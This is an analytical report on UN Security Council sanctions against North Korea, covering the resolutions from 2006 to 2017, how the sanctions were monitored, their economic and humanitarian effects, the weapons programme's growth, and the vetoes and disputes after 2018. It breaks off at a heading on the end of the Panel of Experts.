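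The sponsors insisted that the resolution was binding even without Chapter VII. Its use of the verb "requires" supports them, as does Japan's statement at the meeting that members had agreed on binding measures, recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Democratic People's Republic of Korea's Missile Launches* (2006). But under the International Court's approach in the Namibia case, the negotiations also matter, and China had threatened a veto to keep Chapter VII out of the resolution. A government could therefore reasonably argue either way. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the country "would not be bound" by the resolution, according to Kerr's *Security Council Condemns NK Missile Tests*.

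### The first nuclear test and Resolution 1718

On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. Three days later the Council warned in a presidential statement that a test would bring universal condemnation. North Korea tested on 9 October. American intelligence confirmed the explosion from radioactive debris in the air and put its yield at less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. The Council adopted Resolution 1718 on 14 October.

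The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) gives the full text of the resolution. In the preamble, the Council determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security", a finding under Article 39 that it had avoided making about India and Pakistan in 1998. It then said it was acting under Chapter VII "and taking measures under its Article 41", which covers measures short of force.

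China and Russia had insisted on the reference to Article 41. According to Kerr's *North Korean Test Provokes Widespread Condemnation*, the first American draft cited only Chapter VII, and both governments worried that this could later provide a legal justification for military action. They had reason to worry, because the United States and Britain had used earlier Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003. For the same reason, the final text says that any additional measures would require another decision.

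They also weakened two of the sanctions. The American draft would have banned all transfers of conventional arms to North Korea, but the final text covered only heavy weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. At China's insistence, the Council asked states to inspect North Korean cargo but did not require them to, as the Los Angeles Times' *Security Council Vote Is Unanimous on Sanctions* reported. Wang said China would not take part in inspections. This left a large gap, because China supplied about 70% of North Korea's oil and 40% of its food.

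The sanctions that remained were mostly targeted. States had to stop trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in listed nuclear and missile goods. They had to freeze the assets of people and firms that the Council or its committee named as supporting the weapons programmes, and refuse entry to officials named as responsible for those programmes. They also had to stop selling North Korea luxury goods, a term the Council did not define.

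The Council ordered North Korea itself to do much more than it had asked of India and Pakistan. It demanded that North Korea conduct no more nuclear tests or missile launches, retract its withdrawal from the NPT and return to the treaty. It then decided that North Korea must give up all its nuclear weapons and programmes in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner" and act strictly in accordance with the duties of a party to the NPT. This gave North Korea an obligation to disarm under the UN Charter, whether or not its withdrawal from the NPT was valid.

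The ban on testing in Resolution 1718 used the weaker verb "demands", but the Council treated the ban as binding when it described North Korea's second test, in 2009, as a violation of the resolution. That test therefore broke a Council decision, whatever North Korea's status under the treaty.

North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, told the Council he totally rejected the resolution. He called it "gangster-like" to punish his country while ignoring the American nuclear threat, and said any increase in American pressure would amount to a declaration of war. He then walked out. The American ambassador, John Bolton, compared this to Nikita Khrushchev pounding his shoe on a UN desk, and suggested that the Council consider North Korea's membership of the UN. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, asked members to avoid inappropriate analogies. North Korea's foreign ministry had already claimed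 that, having left the NPT, the country was "no longer bound to international law". This was wrong even if the withdrawal was valid, because North Korea had been a member of the UN since 1991 and Article 25 of the Charter still applied to it.

The contrast with 1998 has legal and political explanations. India and Pakistan had never promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas North Korea had made that promise, accepted technical help as a treaty member, and then broken its safeguards agreement. It had also publicly defied China, whose government called the test "brazen". Security Council Report's *November 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006) described this as a marked change from China's traditional position. North Korea had little trade with anyone except its neighbours, so most Council members could vote for sanctions at almost no cost to themselves.

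### The second test and Resolution 1874

The six-party talks resumed soon after the first test. North Korea began to disable its reactor and blew up the cooling tower in 2008, but the talks then stalled over how to verify its declarations. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that it said was carrying a satellite. The Council condemned the launch in a presidential statement, North Korea left the talks, and on 25 May it carried out its second nuclear test.

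The Council adopted Resolution 1874 on 12 June (United Nations, *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms Democratic People's Republic of Korea Nuclear Test*, 2009). The resolution banned all North Korean arms exports and all arms imports except small arms. This gave the United States most of the conventional arms ban it had wanted in 2006. The resolution also prohibited "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Rockets that carry satellites use much the same technology as long-range missiles, so the new wording covered satellite launches even if North Korea called them peaceful.

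The rules on shipping became more detailed but still did not authorize force. States could inspect a suspect ship on the high seas only if its flag state, the country where it was registered, agreed. If the flag state refused, it had to direct the ship to a convenient port for inspection. Because inspecting a North Korean ship therefore required North Korea's cooperation, the Council also told states not to refuel or service North Korean ships they had grounds to suspect. Soon afterwards an American destroyer followed the Kang Nam 1, a North Korean freighter apparently bound for Myanmar, until it turned back. China voted for the resolution but said countries should have sufficient evidence before inspecting anything and should never use force.

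### How the 1718 Committee and the Panel of Experts worked

Resolution 1718 had set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to run the sanctions. The 1718 Committee asked states what they were doing to comply, examined reports of violations and ruled on exemptions, such as those for humanitarian travel. It could also add goods to the banned lists and name people and firms for asset freezes. It reported to the Council every 90 days. According to Security Council Report, the committee first met on 23 October 2006, under Slovakia's chairmanship, with no experts to help it.

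The committee worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision, which made it slow to name targets. The Council ordered asset freezes in October 2006 without naming anybody, so they applied to no one until April 2009, when the committee agreed on its first names, two trading firms and a bank. States also had to decide for themselves what counted as a luxury until 2013, when the Council gave a few examples, such as yachts and racing cars.

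Resolution 1874 created the Panel of Experts, up to seven investigators appointed by the Secretary-General in consultation with the committee. The first seven came from the five permanent members, Japan and South Korea. The Council added an eighth in 2013. The panel collected and analysed information on violations, recommended improvements, and delivered an interim and a final report in each mandate. The Council renewed the mandate each year until 2024.

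The panel depended on governments to report what they found and let it examine seized goods, because it had no power to conduct searches or compel testimony. In July 2013 Panama stopped the Chong Chon Gang, a North Korean freighter coming from Cuba, and found fighter aircraft and missile parts under more than 200,000 bags of sugar. Cuba said it was sending old weapons to North Korea to be repaired and returned. The panel inspected the cargo and concluded that the shipment had violated the sanctions, and a year later the committee put the company that operated the ship on the sanctions list. In 2016 the Council explicitly banned North Korea from repairing weapons for foreign customers.

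The panel worked under the committee's direction, so governments that disliked its findings could obstruct it. In 2011 China stopped the Council from publishing the panel's annual report, although journalists obtained copies. Governments could also ignore the panel's recommendations. Even so, its reports were the main public record of how North Korea evaded the sanctions, and they gave Council members a common set of facts when they negotiated new sanctions.

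### From named firms to whole industries

The table lists each sanctions resolution with the event that prompted it.

| Resolution | Prompted by | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (14 October 2006) | First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods; ban on luxury imports; asset freezes and travel bans |
| 1874 (12 June 2009) | Second test, 25 May 2009 | Ban on arms exports and most arms imports; Panel of Experts |
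| 2087 (22 January 2013) | Satellite launch, 12 December 2012 | More names; clearer rules on seizing cargo |
| 2094 (7 March 2013) | Third test, 12 February 2013 | Limits on bulk cash and banking |
| 2270 (2 March 2016) | Fourth test, 6 January 2016, and a satellite launch in February | Bans on coal and iron exports, with exemptions; bans on gold, titanium and rare earth exports; ban on aviation fuel imports |
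| 2321 (30 November 2016) | Fifth test, 9 September 2016 | Cap on coal exports; bans on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports |
| 2356 (2 June 2017) | Missile launches since September 2016 | 14 more people and four more organisations on the lists |
| 2371 (5 August 2017) | Two intercontinental missile tests, July 2017 | Full bans on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports; freeze on the number of workers abroad |
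| 2375 (11 September 2017) | Sixth test, 3 September 2017 | Limits on oil imports; bans on textile exports and natural gas imports; no new work permits |
| 2397 (22 December 2017) | Intercontinental missile test, 28 November 2017 | Lower limit on refined oil; return of workers within two years; bans on food and machinery exports |

Until 2016 the Council's sanctions mainly targeted the weapons programmes and the people who ran them. Resolution 2087 was the mildest of the series. It mostly added names to the sanctions list and clarified existing rules, and the Arms Control Association notes that it is the only one that does not refer to Chapter VII and Article 41. The Council warned in it that another launch or test would lead to significant action, but North Korea carried out a nuclear test three weeks later.

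In Resolution 2094 the Council turned to how North Korea moved its money. It told states to block bulk cash transfers that could help the weapons programmes, and to watch North Korean diplomats, who had been carrying cash and goods under diplomatic immunity. These measures were still targeted, because a bank or trader with no connection to the programmes could in principle keep doing business.

Resolution 2270 introduced sectoral sanctions, which restrict whole branches of trade. The Council reasoned that the government could spend earnings from any export on weapons, even if the goods themselves had no military use. The resolution banned exports of iron and of coal, the country's most valuable product, but exempted sales for "livelihood purposes" that did not fund the weapons programmes. In practice, the buyer had to judge what North Korea would do with the money. China bought nearly all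 the coal, and its imports rose in 2016.

The Council replaced that judgment with a fixed cap in Resolution 2321. From January 2017 North Korea could export no more than about $401 million worth of coal or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever limit it reached first. Importing states had to report their purchases on a standard form so the committee could keep a running total. In February 2017 China announced that it would buy no more North Korean coal for the rest of the year. The Council abolished the allowance in August with Resolution 2371, and North Korea has not been allowed to export any of its own coal since.

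The usual count of nine major sanctions resolutions leaves out Resolution 2356, presumably because it only added names to the sanctions list. The other three resolutions of 2017 did much more. In July North Korea tested missiles with intercontinental range for the first time, and on 3 September it set off its sixth and largest nuclear explosion, probably a hydrogen bomb. Eight days later, in Resolution 2375, the Council banned North Korean exports of textiles, the largest sector it had not yet restricted, and put its first general limits on oil supplies to the country.

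The Council restricted refined oil products more tightly than crude. Resolution 2375 capped refined products, such as petrol and diesel, at 2 million barrels a year from 2018, but allowed crude supplies to continue at their existing level. Before that cap took effect, Resolution 2397 lowered it by 75%, to 500,000 barrels. It also capped crude, which supplied North Korea's own refining, at 4 million barrels a year, roughly what the country already received.

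North Korea also earned foreign currency from its workers abroad. The American government estimated that about 100,000 North Koreans worked in other countries and earned their government more than $500 million a year, according to Kile's *International non-proliferation sanctions against North Korea*. The Council froze their number in August 2017, prohibited new work permits in September, and in December ordered states to send the workers home within two years, with a few exceptions. China and Russia, which had resisted stronger sanctions, employed most of the workers, so the order depended heavily on their cooperation.

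By the end of 2017 the Council had also banned North Korea from importing industrial machinery and vehicles. North Korea's foreign ministry called Resolution 2397 "an act of war" and said the country would strengthen its nuclear deterrent.

### Why the permanent members agreed

The Council responded to the 2006 test in five days, but it took 56 days to respond to the fourth test and 82 to respond to the fifth, both in 2016. Those delays reflected hard bargaining, mainly between the United States and China, over how much of North Korea's trade to restrict. The Council responded to the sixth test, in September 2017, in eight days. By then the two governments had already agreed in principle to restrict whole industries, so they were mostly arguing over which ones to add and how tightly to restrict them.

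North Korea's behaviour made it easier for the Council to agree. It carried out two nuclear tests in 2016, then another nuclear test and 23 ballistic missile tests in 2017. China and Russia had voted for every earlier order to stop, and North Korea would have learned from a veto that it could safely ignore those orders. Neither government wanted a nuclear-armed North Korea, which could encourage Japan and South Korea to build their own nuclear weapons and gave the United States a reason to strengthen its forces in the region. In July 2016, the United States and South Korea had announced that they would deploy an American missile-defence system, and China complained that its radar could see into Chinese territory.

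The United States also gave up its most severe proposals. In the negotiations on Resolution 2375, it called for the strongest possible sanctions but dropped its proposal for a complete oil embargo to win Chinese and Russian support, as Kile describes. Chinese officials reportedly feared that an embargo would cause unrest in North Korea that could spread across the border. The American draft also proposed an asset freeze on Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, but the final text left him out. The Council could still tighten the remaining oil limits after another test, and it did so in December.

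China and Russia wanted a serious attempt at negotiation in return. They proposed that North Korea stop its nuclear and missile tests while the United States and South Korea stopped their joint military exercises. After the sixth nuclear test, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, called the idea insulting. China and Russia voted for the sanctions anyway, which suggests that other considerations mattered more to them in the short term.

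China probably supported the 2017 resolutions partly because of what the United States might do without them. That year President Trump repeatedly threatened North Korea with military force, and the United States was starting to penalise Chinese firms and banks that did business with it. On 20 September he signed an order that could shut any foreign company that traded with North Korea out of the American financial system. China objected to such penalties on principle. In the Council it could at least negotiate over the measures, and any resolution it supported would stop short of authorising force. This explanation is partly inference, but it fits the votes, in which China and Russia resisted each draft, obtained concessions and then voted in favour.

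China and Russia could also support severe sanctions and still prevent the economic collapse they feared, because a vote committed them to less than it seemed to. Most of North Korea's trade crossed the Chinese border, so China could decide how thoroughly to enforce the rules it had accepted. In September 2017 the Panel of Experts reported that North Korea was still exporting almost all the goods the Council had banned, often through third countries, and that enforcement lagged far behind what the Council's aims required. The Panel blamed this partly on states that had no suitable laws.

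In Resolution 2397 the Council also promised to restrict oil further if North Korea tested another nuclear weapon or intercontinental missile. This was the closest it came to an automatic penalty, but any new limit would still need another resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

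## What the sanctions did to North Korea's economy and weapons programme

For about ten years, the Security Council's sanctions had little visible effect on North Korea's trade. The broad bans of 2016 and 2017 then ended nearly all its recorded exports and, according to the most detailed estimate, cut real incomes by about 15%. They did not stop the weapons programme. North Korea had perhaps 10 to 20 warheads when the Council adopted the last of those bans, and by January 2026 it had about 60.

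North Korea publishes very few economic statistics, so researchers rely on other countries' customs records, satellite images of its lights at night, and prices that informants collect in its markets. These sources have different weaknesses and sometimes conflict.

### Trade under the early sanctions

Noland (2009), in *The (Non) impact of UN sanctions on North Korea*, found that the first nuclear test and Resolution 1718 had no perceptible effect on North Korea's trade with China and South Korea, then its two largest partners. He plotted the data and used time-series models to check whether trade had departed from its earlier pattern. Many people had expected a test to have disastrous diplomatic consequences. Noland suggested that North Korea may have correctly judged that the penalties would be modest, or else valued the bomb so much that it would have accepted harsher ones.

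Resolution 1718 banned luxury goods but left most ordinary trade alone, so luxury imports are a better test of it than total trade. *The Impact of UN Sanctions on North Korea's Luxury Goods Imports* (Jeong and Bang, 2017) used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from their size and the distance between them, and found that the resolutions of 2006 did not reduce luxury imports. Four countries, chiefly China, supplied 91% of these goods in 2007, so the ban depended mainly on them.

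North Korea's recorded trade rose more or less continuously for years, according to 38 North's *Economic Sanctions and the Nuclear Issue* (2017), which warns against reading too much into the rise. About 90% of the recorded total was trade with China, and the figures typically left out trade with South Korea. Trade with all other countries was so small that one successful or failed deal could change it noticeably.

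### What the bans of 2016 and 2017 did to trade

The first mineral bans, in March 2016, had little effect. Apart from coal and iron, which the Council partly exempted, they covered about 1% of North Korea's exports to China. The full bans of August 2017 covered 58%, and by the end of that year the Council had banned almost all of North Korea's exports.

*The Impacts of Economic Sanctions and COVID-19 on the North Korean Economy* (Lee, 2022) divides trade with China into goods the Council had banned by the end of 2017 and goods it had not. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars.

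| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to China, banned goods | 2,572 | 1,548 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Exports to China, other goods | 62 | 102 | 170 | 208 | 48 |
| Imports from China, banned goods | 1,402 | 1,177 | 399 | 74 | 15 |
| Imports from China, other goods | 1,790 | 2,150 | 1,818 | 2,515 | 476 |

Trade in banned goods collapsed while trade in other goods grew until 2019. This is strong evidence that the sanctions caused the collapse, because a general recession would have reduced both. Lee estimated the losses by subtracting each year's trade in banned goods from the 2016 level. Over four years, the losses came to $8.71 billion in exports and $3.94 billion in imports.

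This method assumes that trade would otherwise have stayed at its 2016 level. It also attributes all the exports lost in 2020 to sanctions, although the closed border would have stopped much of that trade anyway. And customs records leave out smuggling. The UN's Panel of Experts reported an estimate that North Korea shipped about 3.7 million tonnes of coal abroad in the first eight months of 2019, worth some $370 million, although recorded sales were close to zero. The true loss was therefore smaller than Lee's figure, but still very large for a country this poor.

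Imports held up much better than exports. In 2019 North Korea bought about $2.4 billion more from China than it sold there, and it is not clear how it paid. NCNK's *China-DPRK Trade* lists foreign investment, aid and reserves held abroad among the possibilities, and notes that almost no hard data exist on any of them. While the money lasted, ordinary goods kept arriving, so the bans did less harm than one would expect from the export figures.

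### Night lights, factories and prices

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, made the most detailed estimate of the damage inside the country. They took a South Korean institute's list of 2,960 companies named in two North Korean state newspapers, and used the manufacturers and power plants on it to work out which industries each of 174 counties depended on. This told them how much of each county's manufacturing the export bans covered. They then checked whether the more exposed counties lost more night-time light, as seen by satellite, between 2013 and 2019. The satellite passes over at about 1:30 in the morning, when most street lights outside Pyongyang are off, so much of the light probably comes from factories working at night.

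For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, a county became about 3% dimmer relative to the others. The output estimate uses data from similar counties in China, where a 1% change in light goes with a change of about 0.42% in output. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure was 34 points more exposed than one at the 25th, so its manufacturing output fell by about 4% more (34 × 0.29% × 0.42).

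Kim and colleagues built a model of trade among the counties to estimate the loss to the whole country. Comparing counties cannot measure that loss, because a county with no banned exports is still harmed if its customers elsewhere become poorer. In the model, the sanctions reduced manufacturing output by 12.9% and real income by just over 15%. The export bans alone reduced manufacturing output by 6.4%.

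These figures depend on bold assumptions. The researchers estimated each company's size from the number of times a newspaper mentioned it, and the materials each North Korean industry uses from a 2002 Chinese table. The data do not cover farming or services. The evidence on imported inputs is also weaker, because the researchers found no effect on light from losing access to them when they used 2013 as the starting year. When they assumed that the government subsidised the banned inputs, the estimated loss of output shrank to 9.6%, but the loss of income grew because households had to pay for the subsidies.

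In quarterly price data for 72 products in six cities, goods that North Korea could no longer legally import became about 38% more expensive relative to other goods. This did not happen in Pyongyang, where the elite lives, which suggests that the government sent scarce goods there. The difference between Pyongyang and the other cities is not statistically significant, but it fits earlier research. Yong Suk Lee (2016), in *International Isolation and Regional Inequality*, found that as sanctions increased, the capital, manufacturing cities and trading towns near China became brighter at night relative to the rest of the country.

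Other studies of night lights broadly agree. *Are economic sanctions against north korea effective?* found that growth in light from 25 major cities slowed from 2016. Moon's *Dark North Korea "5.4% Decrease in Nighttime Illumination After UN Sanctions"* describes a South Korean study in which light fell by about 5.4% a year from 2017, except in places with active trade. The slowdown in the cities could have had other causes, because the study compared earlier and later years without an unaffected group.

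The satellite images can also be inaccurate. *Measurement errors in popular night lights data may bias estimated impacts* (Kim, Gibson and Boe-Gibson, 2024) describes two common errors. Some satellite data blur light into neighbouring areas, and some record very dim light as none, which is a serious problem in a country as dark as North Korea. Kim, Kim and their co-authors used the newer of the two main satellite systems partly to avoid the blurring.

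### Separating the sanctions from the pandemic

North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out COVID-19, and its imports from China fell by about 81% that year. In a study comparing 2016 with 2021, damage from the border closure would look like an effect of the sanctions. Kim, Kim and their co-authors avoided this problem by using no data after 2019.

Lee estimated the pandemic's effect from imports of goods that the Council had not banned. These fell from $2.52 billion in 2019 to $476 million in 2020, and since no new sanctions had come into force, he attributed the whole drop of about $2 billion to the pandemic. On his figures, one year of closed borders reduced North Korea's imports by about twice as much as an average year of sanctions. This comparison probably understates the effect of the sanctions a little, because a country that has lost its exports may eventually have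 to buy less of everything.

Prices can also help separate the effects of the border closure from those of the sanctions. *Impact of COVID-19 and border closures on North Korean markets* (Jung, Kim and Kim, 2024) compared rice prices, fuel prices and the exchange rate in North Korea with those in China and on world markets. If North Korean prices stop following foreign ones when the border closes, the closure has probably cut off the country's markets, because the sanctions were already in place.

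However, a more recent satellite study, 38 North's *A New Look at North Korea’s Economic Redistribution During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026), found that night lights became brighter during the pandemic. Even in the remote north-eastern province of North Hamgyong, where the increase was comparatively small, they brightened by 21.6%. The study suggests that the pandemic may not have done severe economic damage, perhaps because activity was already low or because sanctions had made the country more self-sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse in imports. The lights may have brightened because North Korea burned coal at home that it could no longer sell abroad. If so, the sanctions partly caused the increase, and researchers who use night lights to measure the economic damage from sanctions would underestimate it.

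### The weapons programme over the same years

North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 2017. It launched no ballistic missiles in 2018, and that April Kim Jong Un announced an end to nuclear and intercontinental missile tests. He said that further tests were unnecessary because the weapons were complete, and six nuclear tests may have given his engineers most of what they needed. The pause therefore may not show that the sanctions worked, although Kim, Kim and their co-authors note that its timing might suggest they did.

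North Korea ended its pause in missile tests in May 2019 with short-range launches. In 2022 it fired around 70 ballistic missiles, far more than in any earlier year, including its first of intercontinental range since 2017. In 2023 it tested a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which crews can launch at shorter notice than a liquid-fuel one because they do not have to fuel it first. It has since unveiled a newer model, the Hwasong-20.

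Outsiders know less about North Korea's stock of bomb material, because IAEA inspectors have been out of the country since 2009. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that at the beginning of 2025 North Korea had about 40 kilograms of separated plutonium and between 330 and 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The uranium range is wide because nobody outside the country knows how many enrichment plants it has or how steadily they run. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure the uranium would make between 13 and 74 bombs, though a skilled designer could use less in each.

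The known uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon has an estimated annual capacity of 8,000 to 16,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. It takes about 200 units to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, so the plant could produce some 40 to 80 kilograms a year, enough for two or three bombs. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that North Korea had four enrichment sites and ran them every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

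North Korea is still expanding its nuclear facilities. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that activity at the Yongbyon reactor had increased rapidly and that the plutonium separation plant was also busier (Euronews, 2026). In November he told the agency's board that North Korea had started another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. The agency relies on satellite images and public sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), so it can see a new building but not what is inside.

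Kristensen and Korda of SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90. SIPRI's estimate of assembled warheads has risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to Asia Economy's *President Lee* (2026). Some of that increase may come from new information or assumptions rather than new bombs. In April, Grossi gave a vaguer but compatible figure of "a few dozen".

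### Income that the sanctions did not stop

North Korea has replaced much of its lost export income with stolen cryptocurrency. Jonathan Fritz, an American official, told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country had probably stolen more than $2 billion in 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year*, 2026). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency transactions, put the figure at $2.02 billion, 51% more than in 2024.

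North Korea also earns money from workers abroad, although the Council ordered all states to send them home by the end of 2019. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments, published new estimates in September 2026. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates the 2025 income at $450 million to $800 million, from 35,600 to 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia has 15,000 to 30,000, some on student visas. The American estimate from before the restrictions falls within that income range, so the order may have had little lasting effect.

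Some of these workers are IT specialists who get jobs with foreign companies under false pretences. On 28 October 2026 the United States sanctioned eight North Koreans, two Russians and one organisation over such schemes, according to The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026).

The thefts and the labour together brought in an estimated $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion in 2025, about as much as all North Korea's exports to China in 2016. Unlike exports, theft does not provide jobs for miners or textile workers, and the thieves lose part of what they steal when they convert it into usable money. But the proceeds go straight to the government, which may find them more useful for weapons than coal revenue was. The estimates come from governments that want stricter enforcement and from a company that sells tracing services, though the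 labour estimates are given as wide ranges, which suggests some care.

Russia has become the other large source of income. North Korea has supplied it with shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine since 2023, in violation of the Council's ban on arms exports, and also sent troops in 2024. The monitoring governments said in 2025 that Russia had delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, over twice the annual limit. Outsiders do not know the full price Russia has paid for the weapons, but estimates run into billions of dollars, and payment may include military technology.

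### Harm to civilians and the exemptions for aid

The Council's resolutions said that the sanctions were not intended to harm North Korea's civilians. If incomes really fell by about 15%, the sanctions harmed them anyway. The textile ban cost factory workers their jobs, and prices seem to have risen more outside the capital. The workers abroad are harmed by their own government, which takes 80 to 90% of their wages by MSMT's estimate.

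It is much harder to tell whether the sanctions made people hungrier. Rice prices stayed fairly stable after the 2017 bans. Corn, a cheaper substitute, almost doubled in price between January 2020 and August 2021, but Lee links that to the border closure and falling incomes. A UN-supported survey in 2017 found that 19% of young children were too short for their age, a sign of long-term malnutrition, down from 28% in 2012. The survey took place before the widest bans could have had much effect. The last international UN staff left in March 2021, so later estimates of hunger are based on little evidence.

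The sanctions obstructed aid. The import bans of December 2017 covered the pumps and steel pipes that a clean-water project needs. Aid agencies could apply to the 1718 Committee for an exemption, but approval could take months. Banks also became unwilling to handle lawful transfers, and the channel that UN agencies used to send money into the country broke down in 2017. In 2019 researchers for the campaign Korea Peace Now estimated that delays and funding shortfalls had contributed to almost 4,000 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children. They used a model rather than death records, and did not separate the effect of sanctions from that of donors' reluctance to pay.

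The committee issued clearer guidance in August 2018 and then approved requests more quickly. In 2020 it gave agencies nine months instead of six to deliver approved goods. In December 2022 the Council exempted humanitarian work from the asset freezes in all its sanctions, but an agency bringing a banned pump into North Korea still needs permission. By then North Korea's own border closure had become the larger obstacle, since it kept out aid workers and many approved supplies.

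### Whether the sanctions failed or came too late

The Council ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, and the sanctions have so far failed to make it do so. Incomes fell and foreign earnings collapsed, but the government went on making bombs, so the failure is harder to blame on a lack of economic damage. Critics of sanctions infer that economic pressure will not change the government's mind, because it regards the weapons as protection against attack and can shift most of the hardship onto its people.

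Defenders of the sanctions reply that the Council waited too long. North Korea had shown foreign visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 and had tested five nuclear devices by the time the Council banned its coal exports outright. It already had the machines and the knowledge, which no trade ban could remove. The full set of bans was then in force for only about two years before the pandemic, and China never fully enforced it. On this view, the Council has tried only late and incompletely enforced sanctions, and nobody knows what the same measures would have done in 2006.

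Kim Jong Un's negotiations with the United States suggest that the later sanctions hurt. At a summit with President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle nuclear facilities at Yongbyon if the United States would agree to lift the main economic parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017. His foreign minister said Kim wanted relief from measures that affected civilian life, not from the ban on weapons technology. Trump refused, partly because the offer left out other sites, and the talks collapsed. Kim might not have kept his side of the bargain, but he would probably not have made the offer if the sanctions had done no harm.

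The sanctions may at least have slowed the programme. In *Efficacy of Economic Sanctions against North Korea*, Park (2022) infers from the pattern of light around nuclear facilities that the government moved electricity and other resources away from nuclear work as sanctions increased. But outdoor light is a poor guide to what centrifuges produce inside a building, and North Korea may have plants that outsiders have not found.

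A year-by-year record of how much bomb material North Korea made would be better evidence. Inspectors with full access could reconstruct it from plants' operating logs and the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind, as they did in South Africa. The sanctions probably slowed the programme if output dipped after 2017 and recovered when Russian oil and money arrived, but probably did not if output rose steadily throughout. Purchasing records would also show whether engineers had to wait for foreign parts or pay more for them.

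Without that access, the evidence on whether sanctions slowed the weapons programme is mixed. North Korea was already enlarging the Yongbyon enrichment plant in 2021, before Russia started buying its shells, which suggests that the sanctions were not holding it back much. But SIPRI's estimate of the arsenal has doubled since 2023, as trade with Russia grew, so the sanctions may have been limiting production before then. The warhead estimates are too rough to show whether, or exactly when, production sped up.

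## 2018 to 2026: vetoes, lost monitoring and the dispute over Iran

The Security Council has imposed no new sanctions on North Korea since December 2017. China and Russia began asking for relief from the existing sanctions in 2018 and vetoed an American draft resolution for more in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia ended the UN's independent monitoring of the sanctions. The permanent members now also disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. Iran belongs to the NPT, but members of its parliament have drafted bills to leave it, so the Council may face its first withdrawal since North Korea's.

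### The proposals to ease sanctions

North Korea paused its missile tests in 2018, and Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Singapore that June. China and Russia thought the Council should reward this. The Council had said in its sanctions resolutions that it was prepared to strengthen, modify, suspend or lift the measures in light of North Korea's compliance, and China argued that it was time to use this "reversal clause". The United States replied that a pause in testing was not compliance, because the Council had ordered North Korea to give up its weapons.

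The dispute soon reached the 1718 Committee, which oversees the sanctions. In July 2018 the United States told the committee that North Korea had already exceeded its annual limit on refined oil through smuggling at sea, and asked it to stop further deliveries. China and Russia asked for more evidence, which prevented a decision because the committee works by consensus.

In December 2019 China and Russia circulated a draft resolution to lift the bans on exports of seafood, textiles and statues, exempt rail and road projects between the two Koreas, and cancel the order to send North Korean workers home. Like Kim's request to Trump in Hanoi that February, it would have relieved the civilian economy and left the arms embargo in place. American officials had estimated that North Korea's textile exports alone were worth about $760 million a year before they were banned. China and Russia circulated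 a revised draft in late 2021, but neither version came to a vote.

### The vetoes of May 2022

North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022. The United States then proposed a resolution to cut the annual limit on North Korea's crude oil imports from 4 million barrels to 3 million and the limit on refined products from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. It would also have banned tobacco sales to North Korea and frozen the assets of Lazarus, a North Korean government hacking group. On 26 May thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it, the first time either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea.

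The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said North Korea had already launched six intercontinental missiles that year. She argued that the Council had made its decision in 2017, when it promised to restrict oil further after another such launch. But the Charter does not oblige a permanent member to vote for a resolution carrying out such a promise.

According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, blamed the United States for the tension, saying that North Korea had taken steps to calm matters in 2018 and Washington had not responded in kind. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that sanctions since 2006 had brought neither security nor disarmament, and that nobody could expect North Korea to disarm in return for promises without guarantees. Both governments said they would have accepted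 a presidential statement. Thomas-Greenfield answered that the United States had proposed weaker press statements after earlier launches and had been told that these might destabilise the peninsula.

The General Assembly debated the vetoes on 8 June. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday’s Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022), this was the first debate under a rule, adopted a month before the vote, that requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto. The Assembly can make a permanent member explain itself in public, but it cannot adopt the sanctions in the Council's place.

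Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months earlier had clearly made cooperation harder, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia and China had been trying to loosen the sanctions since before the war. Arms purchases are not an obvious explanation either, because Russia was not yet buying North Korean shells on a large scale. China may also have felt less need to compromise than in 2017, when Trump was threatening North Korea with force.

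### How Russia ended the Panel of Experts

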